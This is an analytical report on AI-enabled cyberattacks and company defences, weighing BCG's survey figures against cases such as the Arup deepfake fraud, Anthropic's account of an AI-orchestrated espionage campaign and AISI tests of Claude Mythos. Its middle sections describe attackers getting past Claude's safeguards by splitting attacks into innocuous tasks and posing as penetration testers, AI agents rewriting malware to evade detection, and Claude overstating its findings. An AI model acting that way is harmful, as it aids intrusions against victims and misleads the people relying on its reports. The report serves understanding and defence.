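The multinational engineering firm that lost $25 million is almost certainly Arup, a British company. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a phishing email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom and invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, doesn't name the company but describes what the police found. The fraudsters had downloaded public clips of the officer and used them to fake the conference in advance. They gave the employee instructions during the meeting, ended it on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

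Everyone in the video conference except the victim was an imitation, according to a police superintendent cited in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The employee was suspicious at first but made 15 transfers. Fortune (2024) reported that the fraud was discovered only when the employee checked with head office. About a week passed between the first contact and the company's inquiries.

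AI mattered here, since the fake colleagues made an unusual request look normal. But Arup told Fortune that the fraudsters had compromised none of its internal systems. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) and said that it "wasn't even a cyberattack in the purest sense". A SOC would have had little to notice, because a real employee was making the payments with their own access.

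The case also doesn't support BCG's claim that attackers now impersonate executives on live video. Police found that the video was a recording and that the victim had no real conversation with anyone in it. A fake that can answer questions is much harder to make. After the fraud, Greig tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software, which took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing. The tools have improved since then, so live impersonation may well be practical now, but BCG would need another case to show it.

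The $1 million fine concerns Lingo Telecom, a telephone company in Texas. On 21 January 2024, two days before the Democratic presidential primary in New Hampshire, the state's voters received 9,581 automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the telephone number of a local political operative who had nothing to do with them. WBUR (2024) reported that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had organised the calls. Kramer faced criminal charges and a separate proposed fine of $6 million.

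Lingo's customer, Life Corporation, sent it the calls, and Lingo put 3,978 of them on the telephone network. Lingo was not the target, and nobody broke into its systems. American telephone companies must label each call according to how much they know about the caller. Lingo gave these calls the highest label, which certifies that the caller has a right to use the number displayed. It relied on Life Corporation's promise to check this, on its own earlier research into the company and on their 16 years of business together.

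The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed a $2 million penalty for the false labels and settled for $1 million. The settlement, *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), concerns caller identification rules. Lingo would have broken the same rules if a human impressionist had recorded the message. AI made the imitation of Biden cheap and convincing, which is a good reason to worry about elections. The case is close to irrelevant as evidence about companies' defences against AI-enabled attacks. The closest lesson for companies is to check what their customers tell them.

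The ransomware attack on a health care provider is the only one of the three cases in which an intruder entered a company's computers. In its article, BCG calls it an "advanced AI-enabled ransomware attack" that locked patient records, billing and scheduling systems and forced the provider to delay surgery. BCG doesn't name the provider or give a date, country or source. In the press release, BCG (2025) describes the same case without saying that the ransomware used AI, although it introduces all three cases as examples of how AI helps attackers.

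No public source identifies the provider or shows that investigators found the attackers had used AI. The security site HEAL Security mentions an AI-powered ransomware attack on an Indian health care provider, in which the attackers reportedly used AI to map the network. That could be the same case, but no public evidence connects the two. JADEPUFFER can't be the attack in question, because researchers documented it in 2026, after BCG's report.

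Damage alone doesn't show that an attack used AI. Ransomware was disrupting hospitals long before criminals had capable language models. Journal of AHIMA's *AI agents are changing ransomware attacks on healthcare organizations* cites a 2022 study in which 44.4% of ransomware attacks on health care organisations disrupted care, for example by shutting down electronic records or forcing hospitals to cancel treatment. Microsoft describes attackers who reached a hospital's scheduling system and medical records through an unpatched flaw in old software, which requires no AI. Until BCG or the provider publishes more, the provider's case can't count as evidence of an AI-enabled attack.

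One of the three cases, Arup, is a confirmed AI-enabled attack on a company. It was serious, but it happened almost two years before BCG published its report, and it was a payment fraud rather than an intrusion. Better-documented cases of intruders using AI exist and would have strengthened BCG's argument.

### Could the true share be higher than 60%?

Weak evidence for the 60% doesn't mean the true figure is lower. If AI improves deception, the most successful AI-enabled attacks will be the ones that victims don't recognise. Arup discovered that it had been defrauded after losing $25 million, but a company that pays one false invoice for $4,000 may never find out. One that does may assume that a person wrote the fraudulent email. The FBI has warned that its own count of AI-related complaints and losses may be too low, and Greig said that frauds like Arup's happen more often than many people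 realise.

Official records are also inconclusive. The Hong Kong police began keeping separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023 and had recorded only three cases by the end of May 2024. Such fraud may have been rare then, or victims may not have recognised or reported it.

A survey can miss AI-enabled attacks that companies don't know about, and it can count attacks that companies wrongly blame on AI. If 65% of the companies that faced an AI-enabled attack know about it, and 20% of the others wrongly think they faced one, a survey result of 60% would mean that about 89% of companies had really faced such an attack. If 90% of the companies that faced one know about it, but 40% of the others wrongly think they did, the same result would mean that only 40% had. Nobody has measured either kind of error, so BCG's figure is compatible with both scenarios.

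The answer also depends on what counts as an attack. If one phishing email written with a model's help is enough, 60% is probably too low. Large companies receive phishing constantly, and criminals have had cheap access to language models for years, so it would be surprising if many such companies had gone twelve months without receiving one. But a figure that includes those emails is almost no measure of danger, since spam filters catch most of them. If the company has to have suffered a break-in or lost money, the true share must be lower, but BCG has not published the question it asked its 500 leaders in enough detail to show how much lower. Asking the leaders why they thought the attacker had used AI would have helped a great deal.

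## How do attackers use AI, and how much does it help them?

Much of what is known about attackers' use of AI comes from AI companies' records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers the company caught using its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Google and the security company CrowdStrike have published similar accounts, based partly on break-ins they investigated. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so these cases are better evidence of what attackers can do with AI than of how often they do it.

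### Getting in

The attacker in the cabinet company's story began by reading its website and its employees' profiles. AI lets attackers do this research with little effort. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes attackers who asked AI models to map large companies' finance, security and personnel departments, and the companies' outside partners. One tried to learn the exact make and model of a target's computer, and asked for photos of the person using it. A patient criminal could always have done this, but few would have spent days studying a clerk like Anna. If a model can do it in minutes, smaller companies become worthwhile targets.

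Attackers also search on a scale that no person could manage by hand. One French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside by mistake. Anthropic suspects that this person was an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Most of this person's confirmed breaches used logins from the scan or from a similar search for software developers' access tokens. Ordinary software can scan files for passwords, so AI probably helped more with building and running the system than with the scanning.

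AI can now run most of a phishing operation, as well as correct the grammar of the emails. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking spy, apparently part of the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard, who used AI to register web addresses, set up servers, send the emails and watch for victims who fell for them. The spy intervened mainly to refine the AI's instructions. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

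Voice cloning makes it easier to trick people by phone, a method that already works well. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and the 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 of them. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) reports that people in simulated attacks fell for calls and text messages at a rate 40% higher than for email. But phishing was the way in for 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier. Better-written emails had apparently not made phishing a more common route into companies by the end of 2025, although they may have kept it effective as employees and filters improved.

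Finding an unknown flaw in software used to require rare skill. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had made with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers find before the software's maker knows about it. This exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google had no record of the criminals' requests to a model, but it had "high confidence" that they had used one because of the program's textbook style, its many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The criminals had planned to attack many victims at once. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors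 probably hindered the attack.

A group of Chinese-speaking operators went further and had Claude search for flaws around the clock, even while they were away. One of their automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group's own lab tests confirmed several flaws in a major security product. Two members were undergraduates but not beginners, since they studied computing and one had interned at a security company.

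### After the break-in

Security companies learn to recognise malware, and attackers then have to change it. The Russian-speaking spy gave that job to AI agents, which checked whether security products had detected the malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. Anthropic argues that each new detection used to slow attackers down, but that automating this work reverses that, and attackers can now, "at least in theory", evade detections faster than defenders can create them.

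Other uses of AI in malware are cruder. Google found a program padded with harmless code, apparently written by a model to make the program look innocent. The padding checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Another program, PROMPTSPY, runs on Android phones and sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini model, which replies with the button to press. This kind of malware depends on access to the model, and Google has disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY.

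Once inside, an attacker has to make sense of an unfamiliar network. Models are good at this because they can read settings, documentation and error messages for almost any system. Anthropic found that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates often did not understand the networks they had entered. They gave the AI a goal and let it work out the details. One went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

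The thief then has to find the valuable parts of what may be hundreds of gigabytes of emails and records. Spies once needed analysts and translators for this, but they can now give most of the work to a model. Criminals can also use a model to find the customer records or contracts that a victim would pay most to keep private.

There is less evidence of AI in the final step, extortion. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875, so AI had not made each victim more profitable by the end of 2025. An anecdote from October 2026 suggests that people still handle some negotiations. When an American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." Guy Segal, who heads the Israeli security company Sygnia, told the story in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms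 Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

Attackers don't always pay for the AI they use. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole victims' access keys to AI services and used them to run further attacks, so the victims were billed and the activity looked like theirs. CrowdStrike (2026) reported a campaign that abused companies' own models by sending nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If attackers stole the key to the cabinet company's chatbot, the company could therefore face both a large bill and questions from the police.

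### What banned attackers asked Claude to do

Individual cases can't show what attackers usually want from AI. Verizon's 2026 study includes a broader analysis, done with Anthropic, of 793 people or groups Anthropic banned for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The researchers compared these users' requests with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

The median attacker sought AI help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Nearly all the techniques were familiar. The researchers counted how many known malicious programs already used each one, and the median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

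*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a longer version, published for Anthropic, with 832 accounts and one more month of data. The table shows how many of the accounts used Claude for some common purposes and for one that is rare but dangerous.

| Purpose | Share of 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
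| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others | 6.5% |

Most attackers used Claude to prepare an attack, and far fewer used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines averaged 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

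The share of banned accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, and requests for help with finding user accounts and automatically removing data became more common. But the authors acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic became better at noticing serious attackers, they would make up a larger share of the accounts it banned even if nothing else changed.

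The data also cover only the attackers Anthropic caught, so the most careful ones are probably missing. According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon warned that, given the pace of change, its assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published".

The most important limit is that the catalogue lists techniques, such as stealing passwords or hiding files, but has no entry for an AI agent that chooses its next technique by itself. If an agent carried out 30 familiar techniques without help, the attack would look the same in Verizon's analysis as if a person had carried them out with advice from Claude.

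### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic had already detected a campaign of that kind in September 2025, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

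The group built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The system divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The attackers also pretended to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. People chose the targets, and Claude then examined many of them at once, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the data it took.

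Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person's part took five to twenty minutes. People also had to approve the use of stolen passwords and decide which data to take.

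Claude often overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. These mistakes slowed the attackers down because they had to check everything it claimed to have found. The group also relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, and its own development work was mainly on the system that connected those tools to Claude.

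Outsiders have had little chance to check this account. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that some researchers urged caution because independent validation was limited. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other investigators could have looked for. It also didn't define the unit behind the 80–90%. In the example of the flaw, people did only about 3–4% of the work by time, if the longer reviews went with the longer tasks, so Anthropic must have counted something besides time. Anthropic sells Claude to defenders, and it ended its report by encouraging them to use AI. But the account also makes Anthropic look bad, because criminals fooled its product, so it seems less likely to be invented.

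A month later, BCG claimed that AI agents were attacking without human oversight. This campaign was the best public evidence for that claim, but people had approved each of its major steps. BCG also claimed that agents adapt immediately to defenders. The Russian-speaking spy's self-rewriting malware fits that claim better than this campaign does, but Anthropic reported it only in September 2026. BCG described well where attacks were heading, but its claims were premature.

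### Claude Mythos and the British tests

At the time of BCG's survey, AI was mostly saving attackers time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, reported that attackers had become more productive at studying targets, deceiving people and developing malware in the last quarter of 2025. Three months before its publication, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware to use AI in real operations.

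In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found software flaws people had missed for decades. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected partners so they could secure important software first.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. UC Today noted that Mythos did about as well as its competitors on easier puzzles.

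A second test came closer to a real attack. The institute built a simulated company network in which the model had to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos failed a separate test called Cooling Tower, which simulated an industrial site, because it got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems.

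The simulated networks had no defenders and lacked security tools that many companies use, and the test did not penalize Mythos for setting off alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. The cabinet company resembles the test networks because it has an uninstalled patch and nobody reads its alerts until morning.

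A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on the company network could easily be luck, but the first successes on Cooling Tower are harder to dismiss as chance. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were now doing so well that the institute's tests could hardly measure further progress.

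Some sceptics who thought that Anthropic had exaggerated pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many security benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains. That is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it is little comfort to defenders, because it means more than one company could build such a model. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better on these benchmarks.

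Up to August 2026, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Claude Fable, two of its newer models. All the attackers in its September report who used Claude for hacking used older or smaller models.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 29 October 2026, CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), about the largest agent-run campaign yet described in detail. CrowdStrike reported that a group linked to China combined the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model with ARTEX, free software that coordinates many AI agents. ARTEX is intended for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to try to break into its systems.

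The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American organisations in the defence, semiconductor and nuclear sectors. The agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, over 37 times the human rate, according to Bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI 'โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก'* (2026). *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a single human operator directing the agents. The agents shared information, tried another route when blocked, and avoided computers running intrusion-detection software.

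CrowdStrike had unusually good evidence because the attackers' server sometimes exposed their tools, target lists and the agents' records. But no government or victim had confirmed the findings when Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) appeared in early November.

The number of victims is also uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers continued their work after breaking in at nine organisations, less than 5% of the targets. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, put the number of compromised targets at 140 in the headline. The two figures probably measure different things, and nine is the safer figure for serious intrusions.

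Other investigators found similar attacks. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) reported that Google and its incident response company, Mandiant, had seen attackers use ARTEX and two comparable tools in break-ins since late August. The agents moved through networks, exploited databases and prepared data for theft. CrowdStrike identified four more attackers whose agents had chosen and carried out actions between May and August. It also found a separate ARTEX campaign that stole data from South Korean financial companies. Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reported that the security company Kaspersky had described Chinese-linked attacks using another agent platform, CyberStrikeAI.

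Meanwhile, incident responders, whom companies call after a break-in, were running out of staff. On 9 November, executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll told NBC News that some victims had been turned away when they sought emergency help, but NBC did not report how many. Reuters then surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance companies about what the industry had begun to call "Black October", and Claims Journal published the results on 1 December. The main figures are in the table.

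| Company | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls for help from regular customers | Not stated |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | 60% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones | October 2025 |
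| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Sophos | No change in incidents, but 23% more billable hours | October 2025 |
| Huntress | No change in incidents | October 2025 |

Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Victims it turns away will call other companies, so requests for help can rise faster than break-ins. Counts of incidents that responders handled avoid most of this problem, and several of those also rose sharply, so the increase was probably real, though not universal.

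It is less clear how much of the workload AI caused. The companies' incident counts do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. EconoTimes pointed out in mid-November that the reports did not show that AI explained the workload. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 was wary of the idea that attackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, because the number of severe incidents had stayed level. AI may also have contributed indirectly. In October researchers used it to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and some European governments took sites offline in response. Criminals can exploit newly announced flaws like these whether or not they use AI.

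### Faster versions of old attacks, or a new kind of attacker?

Many security specialists think that AI mostly speeds up known methods. Verizon's figures on familiar techniques are the strongest evidence for this view, and the 2025 espionage group's reliance on ordinary tools also supports it. Google reports that attackers, like everyone else, still use AI most often for research and solving technical problems. Mandiant found that human mistakes and weaknesses in organisations' systems were behind most of the successful intrusions it investigated in 2025. The ARTEX campaign also partly fits this view, since Cornelißen (2026) writes in *ARTEX* that the group probably used agents to gain more access in less time, not for a new kind of mission.

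Others argue that agents now let individuals do what only skilled teams could do before. The clearest example is a lone French-speaking activist who used Claude in the spring of 2026 to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common system for building websites, and broke into at least four sites. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic believes that campaigns on this scale would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Its broader data also support this view, because attackers' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the other parts of their risk score (0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

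Anthropic did not compare attackers of equal skill with and without AI, so its view of what the activist could have done without AI is an informed guess. The espionage groups already had skilled people, so their success doesn't show what a beginner could achieve with AI. The British tests measured what a model can do largely by itself, but only against networks that nobody was defending.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about techniques and the other is about who can use them. Lock picking is an old technique, but a machine that let anybody pick 200 locks at once would still change burglary. If the methods are familiar, the kitchen cabinet company doesn't need new kinds of defence, and the patch it failed to install would still have kept the attacker out of its server. But it can no longer assume that skilled attackers are too few, or too busy with richer victims,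 to attack it.

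## How many companies use AI to defend themselves?

AI could have helped the cabinet company at almost every step of the attack. An email filter might have stopped the false invoice before Anna saw it. These filters learn from earlier messages which combinations of sender, link and wording tend to indicate fraud, and use that to score each new message.

Behaviour analysis can catch an intruder who has the right password. The software learns each employee's habits, such as how much data they normally open, and raises an alert when their account departs far from them, for instance by copying the customer files at midnight. It can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one employee in a hundred each day, a company with 2,000 employees gets 20 a day from this tool alone.

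That is one reason several hundred alerts were waiting at the company's SOC. AI can group alerts by incident, rank them by danger and explain each in a few sentences. Someone still has to be on duty to read them, unless the company lets the software respond by itself. A tool with that permission could have disconnected Anna's computer before the attacker reached the server, but it could also mistakenly disconnect an employee who was only working late.

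Other tools look for flaws in a company's software, predict which ones attackers will use first, and sometimes write the fix. Deepfake detectors check a call for signs of a synthetic voice, though they are much less accurate outside the laboratory. According to Arabian Reseller, the tools BCG recommends include ones that block deepfakes, rank alerts, analyse behaviour and detect fake accounts.

Spam filters have learned from examples for more than twenty years, and companies could buy behaviour analysis long before ChatGPT. These programs use machine learning to answer one narrow question, such as how likely a message is to be fraudulent. A language model can read an alert alongside the company's records and explain what probably happened. An AI agent can then search the affected account's history, examine the suspicious file and lock the account.

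Companies often get machine learning without asking for it, because it comes with their email service or antivirus software. They are more likely to notice a language model or an agent, since they usually have to choose it, pay for it and give it access to their data. A leader who takes "AI" to mean ChatGPT may therefore say the company doesn't use AI to defend itself, even if its email filter has used machine learning for a decade.

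### What the 7% could mean

BCG's *AI Is Raising the Stakes in Cybersecurity* reports that 7% of organisations "have deployed AI-enabled defense". BCG used the same phrase in its press release but also wrote that only 7% "are using AI in defense", which is a broader claim. A company trying out a tool in one office is using it, but its leaders might not say they have deployed it. Neither document defines AI-enabled defence.

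The 7% who have deployed AI-enabled defence and the 88% who plan to deploy it add up to 95%. If leaders had to choose between having deployed it, planning to and not planning to, many of those in the middle of a trial would have chosen "planning to". The 88% could then include many companies that already use some AI, and the 7% would cover only those that had finished introducing it.

The regional results for advanced tools, 29% in Africa and 32% in the Middle East, are harder to explain. In Africa, 29% of the 50 companies would be 14 or 15. If BCG also surveyed 50 companies in the Middle East, 32% would be another 16. Together they would make up nearly all of the roughly 35 surveyed companies worldwide that had deployed any AI-enabled defence, leaving about five among the other 400.

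BCG may have asked only the companies with AI-enabled defence to rate their tools, but at least 26 of those 35 or so companies would then have to be in Africa and the Middle East, which is hardly more likely. A result of 29% requires at least seven companies, of which two say yes, and 32% requires at least 19, of which six say yes. The explanation could hold only if BCG weighted the answers heavily.

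BCG more likely asked a separate question about the products on the market. In Arabian Reseller's story, the 32% refers to "advanced, widely adopted, and proven cybersecurity solutions". That sounds like the top option on a scale of how mature a technology is, which leaders can rate without owning the technology. This reading would also fit BCG's complaint that the market is full of early-stage products. Creamer Media's version of the 25%, as an opinion about the market, may therefore be closer to the original question than BCG's own press release.

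If so, the 25%, 29% and 32% figures measure opinions about products rather than how many companies use them. Hamid Maher would then have misread BCG's own survey when he said that 29% of African businesses have advanced capabilities.

### How 83% of organisations came to be "using" AI

In June 2026, Mallett (2026) reported a much higher figure in *83% of Organizations Are Using AI to Combat Rise of Cyberattacks*. The research firm Omdia had surveyed 380 IT and security professionals in January and February, all members of the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA), a professional body.

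*The Life and Times of Cybersecurity Professionals, Volume VIII* (Marks, 2026) reports that only 37% of respondents said they were currently using AI solutions. Another 46% were considering using them in the near future, and 10% were neither using nor considering them. The 83% figure combines the first two groups.

The claim became stronger each time somebody repeated it. In her commentary, Marks described the 46% who had said only that they were considering AI as "planning to use" it. ISSA's *Life and Times of The Cybersecurity Professional VIII* (2026) said that 83% of organisations "are adopting" AI, and Mallett's headline changed this to "are using". Mallett's first sentence includes those planning to adopt it, but anyone who read only the headline would come away with more than twice the true figure.

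The results for particular uses were misreported in the same way. Marks wrote that half of organisations were using AI to automate scanning and testing, which can't be right if only 37% were using any. The chart covers organisations "utilizing or looking to utilize" AI in each area: 50% chose scanning and testing, 48% predicting risks, 38% detecting threats, 35% fixing vulnerabilities automatically and 32% responding to incidents.

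### Other surveys

The results for AI use in the table range from 7% to 95%. The highest is from *AI in cybersecurity 2026* (2026) by the accounting and consulting firm EY, which surveyed 500 American security leaders at about the time BCG published its report and found that 95% were already deploying AI in security operations. The World Economic Forum's January 2026 outlook found that 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity. The training company SANS Institute reported that active use rose from 50% to 78% in one year, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) covers priorities for AI rather than adoption.

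| Source | Question | Sample | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | Has deployed AI-enabled defence | 500 senior leaders worldwide | Published December 2025 | 7% |
| EY | Is already deploying AI in security operations | 500 US security leaders, companies with revenue of $500 million or more | December 2025 to January 2026 | 95% |
| EY | Is no longer in "pilot mode" | Same | Same | 33% |
| World Economic Forum | Has adopted AI for cybersecurity | Organisations worldwide | Published January 2026 | 77% |
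| ISSA | Currently uses AI for security | 380 IT and security professionals | January to February 2026 | 37% |
| ISSA | Uses it or is considering it | Same | Same | 83% |
| BCG | Uses AI tools from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic | 302 CISOs | March 2026 | 64% |
| Journal of Accountancy, on SANS | Actively uses AI in its security strategy | IT and security professionals | 2026 | 78% |
| PwC | Ranks threat detection among its top priorities for AI in defence | Security leaders, from a survey of 3,934 leaders | May to July 2026 | 50% |

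To some extent, the 77% and 78% results independently confirm each other. Help Net Security's *Security teams are turning to AI to survive alert overload* also gives a figure of 77%, from the World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders* (May 2026), but that appears to be the January result again.

Timing can explain only part of the range. If SANS is right, adoption rose quickly, so later surveys should have higher figures. But EY began its survey nine days before BCG published its report, and the two results are 88 points apart.

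Company size matters too. EY surveyed only large companies, and organisations with more than 10,000 employees lead in adopting AI security tools, according to ITPro's *Despite the hype, cybersecurity teams are still taking a cautious approach*. BCG may have surveyed smaller companies, but its 7% and EY's 95% could both be right only if hardly any of BCG's companies resembled EY's. That would be odd, given the clients BCG usually advises.

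### The same company, counted four ways

The definition of adoption probably matters most. Suppose the cabinet company has an email filter that uses machine learning, is trying out a language model that summarises alerts, and hopes to buy an AI agent next year. The World Economic Forum would count it as an adopter, because the Forum asked whether organisations had "implemented any AI-enabled tools" (*Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026 Regional Analysis Middle East and North Africa*, 2026). EY could count it both as deploying AI and as being in pilot mode. In ISSA's survey, the answer would depend on whether the respondent thought of the filter or the agent. In BCG's survey, the company would probably be among the 88% that plan to deploy AI-enabled defence.

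EY's results show the effect of definitions most clearly, because the same 500 people answered every question. While 95% said they were deploying AI, 67% said they were still experimenting with it or exploring a strategy, so at least 62% gave both answers. Far fewer said that AI agents largely ran a particular area of security. The figure was 32% for detecting fraud as it happens, 30% for detecting skilled intruders who stay hidden for a long time, 27% for data privacy and compliance, 25% for risks from suppliers, and 23% each for managing accounts and access and for defending against deepfakes. Georgia CEO's *EY Study* (2026) reports that only 9% of organisations spent at least a quarter of their security budget on AI.

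EY's figure thus ranges from 95% to 9%, depending on how much AI a company must use to be counted. The 9% is close to BCG's 7%, though the two surveys may not have measured the same thing. EY's result does show that a figure below 10% is possible even when nearly all the companies use some AI.

A broad definition also hides large differences in what companies use AI for, because a company that uses it for one task counts the same as a company that uses it for several. In the World Economic Forum's survey, the most common uses were phishing detection (52%), responding to intrusions and unusual activity (46%) and analysing users' behaviour (40%). Among adopters, 80% of those in materials and infrastructure used AI against phishing, while 69% of those in energy used it to detect intrusions and unusual activity.

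These results also make it hard to accept 7% as the share of companies that use any AI-enabled defence. BCG lists behaviour analysis as one such defence. If the Forum's 40% covers only the organisations that had adopted AI, then about 31% of all organisations used AI for behaviour analysis, more than four times BCG's figure for all AI-enabled defences combined.

BCG's later survey supports this. In March 2026, 64% of the CISOs' companies used AI tools from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 63% used those of large security suppliers such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft. BCG noted that the developers' tools mainly complemented specialised security products, so a company might count if an analyst used a chatbot to draft incident reports. Still, adoption can't have risen from 7% to 64% in about three months, so BCG must have asked different questions or surveyed people who knew different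 things.

### Would a CEO and a CISO give the same answer?

BCG's "senior leaders" could be chief executives (CEOs), chief information security officers (CISOs) or neither, and CEOs and CISOs view AI differently. The insurer AXIS commissioned a poll of 500 CEOs and CISOs in the United States and the United Kingdom, and published the results in the World Economic Forum's *Preparedness paradox*.

| | CEOs | CISOs |
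|---|---|---|
| Trust AI tools to help make security decisions | 67.1% | 58.6% |
| Are confident that AI will strengthen their defences | 29.7% | 19.5% |
| Are convinced of AI's returns, United States | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Are convinced of AI's returns, United Kingdom | 69% | 74% |

If AXIS polled about 250 people in each role, the 8.5-point gap in trust is about as large as chance would be likely to produce, and the 10.2-point gap in confidence is clearly larger than that. British CISOs were more convinced of AI's returns than British CEOs. Still, it's plausible that CEOs are more enthusiastic overall, because they hear about AI from suppliers and other executives, while CISOs have to deal with its false alarms.

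Differences in trust of this size can't explain the 7%. If CEOs and CISOs differ by nine points on a question, replacing every CEO in BCG's survey with a CISO would move the result by nine points at most. Differences in knowledge could matter much more, since a CEO may remember only the AI projects that came to the board for approval. EY, SANS and ISSA all surveyed people who work in security or IT, and found far more use of AI than BCG did among senior leaders.

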